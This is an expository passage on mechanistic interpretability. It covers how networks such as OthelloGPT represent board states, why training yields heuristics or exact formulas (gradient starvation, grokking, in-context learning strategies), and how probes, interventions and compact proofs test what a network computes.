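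Li's team trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The probes that worked well were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board themselves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The team therefore changed the activations so that the probe read a different board. OthelloGPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

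Linear probes had identified only about 75% of the squares correctly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes used the labels "black" and "white", while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes that used the labels "current player" and "opponent" were up to 99.6% accurate.

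A linear probe cannot convert between labels that mark a disc as black or white and labels that mark it as the current player's or the opponent's. Black usually moves on odd turns, so a disc is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd turn or to the opponent on an even turn. A linear probe can only add separate contributions from the owner and the turn, and no such sum gives the right answer for all four combinations of owner and turn.

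Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for the new owner to the activations at each layer. They then compared the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

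Some of the 99% accuracy comes from squares that are easy to predict, such as empty ones. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probe's accuracy with that of a board on which discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that board's accuracy and a perfect score, so the network must track most of the colour changes.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that OthelloGPT represents the state of the game and uses it to choose moves. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers increasingly define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state. But a network can meet that definition without learning the rules in a general form.

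### A board computed by many local rules

A person would work out the board by starting from the opening position and turning over discs after each move. OthelloGPT cannot do this in a single pass, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work from 2024 by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who traced how the network updates its record of the board. Lin's team found a neuron that activates if the last move was on square A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then shifts the network's record towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have captured the discs beside it. But the neuron activates regardless of who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake.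 The rule also does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

Other neurons help decide which moves are legal. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. For about three-quarters of these arrangements, Lin's team found a neuron in the later layers that detects the arrangement almost perfectly, though the neuron usually also detects other arrangements that allow the same move. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the prediction depends on many neurons. A later automated search, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), used decision trees to describe when each neuron becomes active. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons it found for enclosing the opponent's discs were concentrated in layers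 5 and 6.

Lin's team thought that OthelloGPT most likely uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm. As with the neurons that add numbers, finding many narrow rules does not settle the question, because a program that followed the rules of Othello exactly and checked every line at once would also need about a thousand separate checks. The neurons that recognise legal moves could be parts of such a program. The neuron for A4 is better evidence for a bag of heuristics, because its rule applies to only one place and is sometimes wrong.

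The network's representation of the Othello board may be more regular than the rules that produce it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts and finds that the linear directions for different squares share structure.

OthelloGPT also seems to use more than one method to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board state. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions even late in the game, so the network was still using that representation.

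### The right moves from the wrong board

Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but a mistaken board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, then two white discs, then a black disc. A network that mistakes the second white disc for a black one can still correctly identify the empty square as a legal move, but it would miscount the discs of each colour.

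The researchers also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, with 100 examples per task. They used openings that all contained the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not recognise a board from the played squares alone. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. Other types of network showed the same pattern, which suggests that the networks group boards partly by their legal moves.

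This result is weaker than it may seem, because a transformer that had never learned to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tests. The scores alone therefore do not show how much a network has learned about Othello. Separately, both transformers learned to identify which colour had more discs. The one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, and the other 75.4%. Since the answer depends on the whole board, much of what the first network had learned about the board must have helped with the new task.

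The results are also consistent with the accurate linear probes. Nanda's team trained their probes on a very large number of games, and the probes' accuracy shows that the network encodes information about the board. The inductive bias probe tests what a network learns from 100 examples, and a network that encodes the whole board may still learn more easily from the legal moves. The mistaken boards were most evident in Mamba, another type of network, rather than in transformers.

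Even OthelloGPT does not follow the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, although its most likely move is almost always legal. They also inserted illegal moves into games. Linear probes could detect these moves from the network's activations and identify which rule each one broke. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information.

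How well a network tracks the board also depends on the games it learns from. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Vafa's team tested a version trained on championship games. It could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. If the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network can learn to predict their games without learning what happens after the moves they avoid.

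## Why training produces heuristics, formulas or both

The Othello networks show how much the choice of training games matters, but data are only one influence on what a network learns. The loss depends only on outputs, so a formula and a set of heuristics that give the same answers have the same loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can record every weight at every step of training, but it calls current understanding "primitive" because the network's design, the data, the task and the learning rule interact in complicated ways. Researchers have had more success studying these influences one at a time.

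### Simple cues come first

A network learning to recognise goldfish could start by relying on the large amount of orange in goldfish pictures. The orange affects the average value of each pixel, which is a first-order statistic. The covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together, is a second-order statistic. Shapes depend largely on higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image networks first classify pictures by their means and covariances and use higher-order statistics only later in training.

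Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on ordinary images in ten classes, then altered images so that their low-order statistics matched those of another class. A photograph of a Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of the goldfish class still looks like a dog, but its fur is reddish. Between about steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the networks tended to put these images in the new class. When the researchers also matched the covariances, one type of network put over 40% of the images in the new class after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to these changes.

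Language models went through a similar sequence. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of text. In the first, each token appeared at its usual overall frequency, regardless of what came before it. In the second, each token depended only on the previous one. The Pythia models predicted these texts best between about steps 64 and 256 of training, peaking earlier on the first kind. Their predictions then got worse until about step 1,000. The larger models later improved again, probably because they had learned to infer the frequencies from the earlier tokens in each text.

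The networks in these experiments stopped relying on the simple cues. Average colour is a poor guide to what is in a photograph, so a network that relied on it would make many mistakes, and gradient descent could still lower the loss a great deal by making the network use other information.

### How one cue can hold back another

A horse called Hans, who became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, was responding to subtle signals that his trainer gave without realising it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses Hans to introduce a similar problem in neural networks. When one cue already gives the right answers, gradient descent does little to make the network use anything else.

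The reason is the loss function. Networks that choose between possible answers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. As the right answer's score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − *p*, which determines how strongly gradient descent pushes the score up. This rate is 0.5 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.01 when heuristics have already raised *p* to 99%. Any other method that could help with the same example then gets a training signal one-fiftieth as strong as it would at 50%.

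Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and two cues always indicate the right one. The first cue is three times as strong as the second, so the right answer leads by 3*w*₁ + *w*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on the cues. If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ grows three times as fast as *w*₂, and nine-tenths of the lead comes from the stronger cue. Suppose a network trains on the weaker cue alone until it gives the right answer a probability of 99%. A network trained on both cues for the same length of time gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% when both cues are present, but only about 67% when the stronger one is missing.

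*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", describes the same effect for cues that differ in how often they appear. Common cues reduce the gradient available for learning rare ones. This may partly explain why a network trained on random sums is slow to learn long chains of carries.

A very small change in the data can cause starvation. In one experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a network with 500 neurons learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When this required a curved boundary, the network used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network ignored the vertical coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, using weight decay and changing the network's design did not help. The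 network learned a curved boundary only when the researchers penalised large scores instead of large weights, which limited how much it could gain from the dominant cue.

The proof in that paper covers only a simplified case, with two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue works equally well on new data, because ignoring the weaker cues prevents the network from learning chance patterns in them.

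Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can rely almost entirely on the simpler of two cues. They made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly. When the researchers replaced the vehicles with vehicles from other images, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they replaced the digits, accuracy fell to chance. Yet one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

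The digits were a perfect cue in that experiment, so relying on them did no harm on similar images. Shah and colleagues then gave networks a simple cue that predicted the answer only 95% of the time, along with 49 complicated cues that were always right. The networks relied entirely on the simple cue and were about 95% accurate on new examples. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complicated ones and reached 100% accuracy.

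Starvation could still explain this, even though the simple cue's mistakes should have pushed the networks towards the better cues. The networks got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had also fitted most of the examples that the simple cue got wrong, probably by memorising them. That left little error to push them towards the better cues. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings and found none that solved the problem, though they note that this doesn't prove that none exists.

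These datasets were artificial. Earlier researchers used such data because they had no general definition of a "feature", according to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gives a definition and proves the bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

Simplicity also depends on how it is measured. Shah and colleagues measured it by counting how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using one cue. If simplicity instead means a short description, the formula for addition modulo 113 is far simpler than a list of 3,800 memorised answers, but the small networks memorised the answers first. A general preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will learn heuristics or a formula.

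### The same scores from smaller weights

A network that already gets every training question right can still reduce its total loss. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this fact to explain why the modular addition networks moved from memorised answers to a formula. With weight decay, the total loss is in effect

total loss = cross-entropy + (*α*/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

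where *α* sets the strength of the decay. Larger scores make the network more confident in the right answers, which lowers the first term, but they require larger weights, which raise the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Once a network has both a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and letting the memorised answers fade.

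Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, or there would be no delay before the network generalises. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one that gave the right answer to every question and one that did so only for the training questions. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table contributed to the output. The simulation showed grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It never generalised when the general table was less efficient, and it generalised at once when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

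The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. The memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each extra training example, but the formula already covers the new example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Weight decay would favour memorising on datasets smaller than this and the formula on larger ones. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of the theory on addition modulo 113.

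| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising needs larger weights as the dataset grows, but the formula does not | Train some networks on random answers, which they can only memorise, and others on enough data to learn the formula | As predicted, though individual networks varied widely |
| A network that has learned the formula will lose it if it continues training on too few examples | Continue training on small subsets of the pairs | Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply from perfect to near zero |
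| That size does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Repeat with several strengths | The results were almost identical |
| Near the critical size, a network may end up using both methods | Train 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs | At least six clearly reached middling accuracy and were still there when training ended |

The second result, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking", is the most persuasive, because few people would have expected a network to lose a perfect method just because it was then trained on fewer examples. The fourth is less conclusive, because the theory allows networks to mix the two methods but does not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partly successful networks would have generalised fully with more training.

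In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 53 generalised only when weight decay was five times stronger. This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. However, the networks with ordinary decay may have needed more time, because grokking is slower with weaker decay and takes dramatically longer as the dataset shrinks.

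Other researchers have explained grokking differently. Thilak and colleagues attributed it to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during training, but Varma and colleagues saw grokking in runs without them. Millidge suggested that the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds a general one. A third account, from 2022, is that a network generalises when it has enough data to determine the right representation of the numbers. Varma and colleagues object that this does not explain why some networks generalise only partly.

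In another account, from 2023, the cause is large initial weights, which let a network memorise quickly but which weight decay takes a long time to shrink. This is compatible with the circuit efficiency explanation, because large initial weights are one reason the general circuit might develop slowly. They probably aren't the reason in modular addition, and Varma and colleagues do not know what the reason is there.

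The main gap in the efficiency account is that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a mild preference for small weights. They also note that modular addition is unusual in having only two kinds of method. A language model has many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they develop, so it may improve gradually rather than suddenly. This would fit how Pythia accumulated its arithmetic heuristics.

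### A few tasks or many

In modular addition, memorised answers and the formula fit the training questions equally well. In other problems, memorised answers fit the training questions better, and a network may learn the general rule first and lose it later.

In one experiment from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a transformer receives a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. During training, every sequence comes from one of a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls. The network could memorise the urns, work out which one the balls probably came from, and predict from that urn's mixture. It could instead ignore the individual urns and estimate the mixture from the balls in the sequence so far.

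Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 70% red balls and one with 20%, and six of the first ten balls drawn are red. A network that has memorised the urns should assign a probability of about 97% to the first urn and 69% to the next ball being red. A network that uses the general rule adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, which gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%. Both calculations are exact, but they rest on different assumptions about which urns are possible. The first calculation is better for the two training urns. For a new urn with 50% red balls, it would keep giving red a probability between 20% and 70%, depending on which training urn seemed more likely, however many balls were drawn.

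Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorised them, while networks trained on many used the general rule. Networks trained on an intermediate number first used the general rule and then gradually moved towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern when networks fitted straight-line relationships or learned labels from examples.

To explain this pattern, they analysed the networks much as Lieder and Griffiths analyse people, by asking what the best method would be under certain constraints. They assumed that a network starts with a preference for simpler methods and shifts towards whichever method fits the data better as evidence accumulates. The balance between the two is

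log odds of memorising = *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup> × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

*N* is the number of training steps. The loss gap is how much better memorising predicts the training data than the general rule does, and the complexity gap is how much more complicated memorising is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by running file-compression programs on the code and data each method needs, then raised the estimate to a fitted power, *β*. *α* and *γ*, also fitted, determine how quickly evidence accumulates.

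Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity gap dominates, so the network uses the general rule. Later, the loss gap can outweigh the complexity gap, and the network then switches to memorising the urns. Adding urns delays the switch because it gives the network more to memorise, which increases the complexity gap, and makes the two methods' predictions more similar, which reduces the loss gap. If *α* were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap and halving the loss gap would make the switch take 16 times as long. With enough urns, the network might never switch.

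With only three fitted numbers for each experiment, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it. In the straight-line task, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula accounts for with a smaller penalty for complexity.

The model allows for only two methods, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to predictions for the training tasks, not new ones. They also acknowledge that the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to compute. Because they compared only outputs, their results do not show whether a network contains two separate circuits.

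This change is the reverse of grokking, where memorised answers came first. The order differs because memorising the urns gives a lower loss than the general rule, whereas in modular addition both methods can fit the training answers and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which networks kept a general method with weight decay but lost it without.

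*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal versions of memorising and general methods, and also finds that more varied data favour a general method. But the general method needs many more items in each sequence. At one level of variety, the best memorising method came close to its lowest loss after about 100 items, while the general one needed about 10,000 to match it. A network trained on short sequences therefore benefits more from memorising.

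### A fixed number of steps

Some exact procedures take too many steps for a single pass through a network. The lamp in the earlier example, which turns on or off with each press of a button, is a simple automaton, meaning a system with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Tracking the lamp through 100 presses and waits, one at a time, takes 100 steps, but a transformer may have only a dozen layers.

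In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as a method whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. For the lamp, a single layer can calculate the answer exactly. Its attention block can count the presses, since it combines information from all the earlier items at once, and its MLP block can check whether the total is odd.

A more general shortcut works for every automaton with a finite number of states. Each item in the input corresponds to a table that lists which new state follows each old one. Merging two neighbouring tables gives one table that covers both steps. Merging 100 tables in pairs leaves 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Seven rounds therefore replace 100 steps, and doubling the length of the input adds only one round.

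Many automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. For example, suppose a person walks in a corridor and stays put whenever a step would take them into the wall at either end. A network can work out where the person ends up by finding the last time they were at a wall and counting the steps since then, which takes two layers however long the corridor is. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained network that located the most recent wall.

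Tracking shuffles of five cards is harder. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can follow arbitrarily long sequences of these shuffles, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. The merging method still works, but it needs more layers as the sequence grows.

The researchers then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 items. For every automaton, including the one for shuffling five cards, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, and even an automaton with two possible inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of that length. But training was unstable, and runs that differed only in their random starting weights often had very different results.

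The learned shortcuts were also less reliable than the ideal ones. In the lamp task, half of the items were presses on average, so a sequence almost never contained 80 presses or more. The networks were less accurate on sequences with unusual numbers of presses, and much less accurate on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues think the networks counted the presses correctly but had learned whether a count was odd or even only for counts they had seen. If so, the networks combined a formula with a lookup table that had missing entries. Transformers stayed accurate on both kinds of test when the researchers trained them to write down the state after each step and gave them a preference for recent items.

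Some problems have no exact shortcut. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compared transformers with threshold circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. Each gate tests whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) also uses TC⁰ to study the limits of transformers.

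Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision. So if standard conjectures are right, no transformer can, in one pass, exactly solve every system of linear equations or always determine whether a set of logical conditions can be satisfied.

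These limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so they do not rule out exact answers to short problems. They also don't apply when a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. But for a long problem outside TC⁰, a single pass can only approximate the answer, no matter how much data the network was trained on. Other restrictions can favour a formula instead. For example, networks trained to predict orbits learned to encode the gravitational force when they were given only two past positions.

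### A learning rule that finds the heuristic

The networks described so far all learned by gradient descent, but brains may learn differently. In an earlier experiment, monkeys had to tell apart two stimuli, one of which produced more activity in the relevant neurons. The best method would weight each neuron by how well it distinguishes the stimuli, but the monkeys seemed to add up the activity and, when the total was high, choose the stimulus that produces more activity.

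A conference abstract from July 2026 reports a neural network model of this task. With gradient descent, the network learned the best weights, but with Oja's rule it used the same heuristic as the monkeys. Oja's rule strengthens a connection when its input and the network's output are active together, and keeps the weights from growing without limit:

change in weight = *η* × output × (input − output × weight)

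Here *η* is the size of the step. The rule contains no term for whether the answer was right. If the inputs vary around zero, the rule finds the direction in which they vary most. If they are all well above zero, the average level of activity dominates and the weights come out nearly equal.

For example, suppose two neurons fire at rates of 12 and 9 for one stimulus, and at 9 and 10 for the other. Oja's rule would settle on weights of about 0.75 and 0.67, which is close to a simple sum. The sums, 21 and 19, distinguish the stimuli, but if both neurons are equally noisy, weights in the ratio of 3 to −1 separate the stimuli about twice as well, because the first neuron fires more for the first stimulus and the second neuron fires less.

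In the model, summing stopped working when both stimuli produced the same total activity. The network then slowly subtracted the average activity and learned weights that did not depend on the heuristic. Oja's rule could explain the monkeys' behaviour because the model's behaviour matches it, though other learning rules might produce the same heuristic. The model also suggests that a heuristic need not save effort, since both sets of weights take the same amount of computation to use.

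### Why both can remain

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, not to leave the network with only its best method. If a heuristic makes some right answers slightly more probable, training therefore tends to keep it, even after the network has learned a formula that would be enough on its own.

Without weight decay, a heuristic that no longer helps can also survive. Once the formula gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the gradient on the scores is at most 0.001, so gradient descent changes the heuristic's weights very slowly. Belrose and colleagues found that their smaller language models got worse again late in training at predicting text generated from simple token frequencies. They speculate that later learning overwrites such early cues, and that larger models have more capacity to keep them.

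Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes a heuristic only if the heuristic adds more to the total penalty than it removes by letting other weights shrink. Suppose the right answer needs a lead of 5 over the other answers, and each method's penalty is the sum of its squared weights. In a circuit with one layer of weights, doubling the lead means doubling the weights, which quadruples the penalty. If a lead of 1 carries a penalty of 1 for the formula and 4 for the memorised answers, the formula alone would incur a penalty of 25 to produce a lead of 5. If the formula supplies a lead of 4 and the memorised answers supply 1, the total penalty is 16 + 4 = 20. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore uses both methods, even though the memorised answers incur four times the formula's penalty for the same lead.

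With two layers of weights, each layer needs to grow by only about 41% to double the lead, so the penalty doubles. The penalty would then be 5 for the formula alone and 4 + 4 = 8 for the same mixture, so weight decay would remove the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in their simplified model.

A network that has learned a formula could also keep memorised answers without affecting its accuracy. On a new question, the memorised answers might add 1 to the score of a wrong answer, but the formula would still add 4 to the score of the right one.

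## How to tell a heuristic from an exact method inside a network

A heuristic that rarely fails can agree with an exact method on every question in an ordinary test. A network that gives a wrong answer for 1 input in 10,000 has a probability of 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.90, of passing all 1,000 random tests. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 30,000 tests, which is three divided by the failure rate. By the same rule, a tester who sees no mistakes in 1,000 random tests can be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than 3 inputs in 1,000.

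Deliberately chosen tests can find a rare failure much sooner than random ones. Consider a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the next five columns. The units digits must add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Each of the next five pairs must add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 of the 100. The probability of such a carry is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 220,000, and a tester would have to draw about 670,000 random sums for a 95% chance of including one. Anyone who knows how carrying works can simply write one down, such as 123,456 + 876,544 = 1,000,000.

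In six-digit sums, a carry can start in any of the six columns and pass through any number of the columns to its left, so there are 21 kinds of carry chain. A tester could try a hundred examples of each with only 2,100 sums.

### Hard questions and patterns in the mistakes

A tester needs a good guess about what makes a question hard in order to choose hard ones, and passing the chosen tests rules out only the weaknesses the tester thought of. Quirke and Barez could predict that their one-layer network would fail on 445 + 555 because they had worked out how far it looked for a carry. Nobody has a complete list of the hard cases for a network that translates sentences.

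Testing a network on out-of-distribution inputs is most informative when the network gets them right. If a network trained on five-digit sums can also add ten-digit numbers, it can't be relying on a table of five-digit answers. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have misread the longer numbers before adding them.

Which sums a network gets wrong can reveal more about its method than how many it gets wrong. A network that failed every sum with the six-column carry would make only four or five mistakes in a million random sums. A network with no such weakness might make as many mistakes on unrelated sums where two answers happened to have nearly equal scores. To tell these cases apart, a tester can write new sums that share one property with a failed sum, such as its chain of carries or its first digit. If the network gets nearly all the new sums with the same chain wrong,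 it has no working method for that chain. Repeating the failed sum doesn't help, because a single pass is deterministic and produces the same scores each time.

### What a probe can read

The next step is to look inside the network, but a linear probe can find a quantity that the network has not computed. If a layer holds two numbers, each along its own direction, a linear probe for their sum will succeed even if the network has not yet added them, because the probe can add them itself. A successful linear probe for the last digit of the sum is better evidence. The probe cannot work out that digit from separate representations of the two numbers, so the network must already have combined them.

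In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from this warning, reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. A simple probe could still separate positive from negative film reviews more accurately than chance.

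A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with praise. The paper therefore recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Finding out whether the trained network uses the information a probe detects still requires an intervention.

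### What an intervention can establish

The result of an intervention can depend heavily on the value that replaces the original activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 selected neurons also mattered for new questions.

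When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed between questions by only 0.12. The network needed this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about Paris in particular, even though the earlier results would usually count as good evidence that the neurons hold information about capitals.

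A researcher can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by swapping one of its intermediate values for the value from another run. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network sums three numbers by adding the first two, then the third. The researcher runs it on 5 + 1 + 7 and on 2 + 3 + 4, finds the directions that supposedly hold the first partial sum, and copies their values from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, this replaces 6 with 5, and the network should answer 12 instead of 13. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

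A high score is convincing only if the researcher used a simple function to locate the partial sum. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the function used to locate the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reports a score of 100% on a language task with models whose weights were still random, which means the function had in effect supplied the algorithm it was supposed to find.

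Restricting the search to linear functions avoids this, but networks may encode some things nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a function to allow, but they found that simpler functions were enough as training progressed. A researcher could therefore report how complex a function the trained network needs, compared with an untrained one.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

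Even a well-tested circuit may be only part of what produces the answer. Suppose a network has a formula and a set of memorised answers, and either is enough to answer the training questions. If a researcher keeps only the formula, the network still answers these questions correctly, so the formula is sufficient. But the network also answers them correctly if the researcher removes only the formula, so the formula is not necessary.

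A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. One check is to damage the same part in the isolated circuit and in the whole network. If only the isolated circuit fails, something outside the circuit can compensate for the damaged part.

The score for a circuit also depends on which connections the researcher leaves active during the test. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five small Pythia models continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C D A B C, for example, the model should predict D. An automatic search built each circuit by selecting individual connections between components. Many researchers test such circuits by keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including those the search did not select. Keeping these extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage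 points.

An average can also hide the cases that would distinguish a heuristic from an exact method. In random six-digit sums, a carry passes through three or more further columns in only about 1 sum in 740. A circuit that lacks the parts for handling long carries could therefore still match the network on more than 99.8% of sums. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. They also cite evidence that one of the best-known circuits, which works out who receives something in a sentence, fails on some ordinary inputs.

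### Proofs of accuracy from a circuit

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check one by one, so the researchers could compare the accuracy guaranteed by shorter proofs with the true accuracy.

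Each network had a single attention head and no MLP block. The head gave larger numbers more weight and copied numbers to the output according to their weight. Increasing a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4. For the numbers 40, 39, 12 and 5, the 40 gets about 77% of the weight and the 39 gets nearly all of the rest, so 40 gets the highest score.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. The shortest proofs also use the account of what the attention head does, and assume that whatever the account leaves out has the worst possible effect.

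| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Use the full account of the circuit | 70.2% | About 2 million |

These are averages over the 151 networks. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in all three rows, but the accuracy the researchers can guarantee falls. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the account more closely.

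Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. If 100 leftover terms, each of size 0.01, have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Some of the short proofs guaranteed less than 0.001% accuracy for this reason. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case guarantees.

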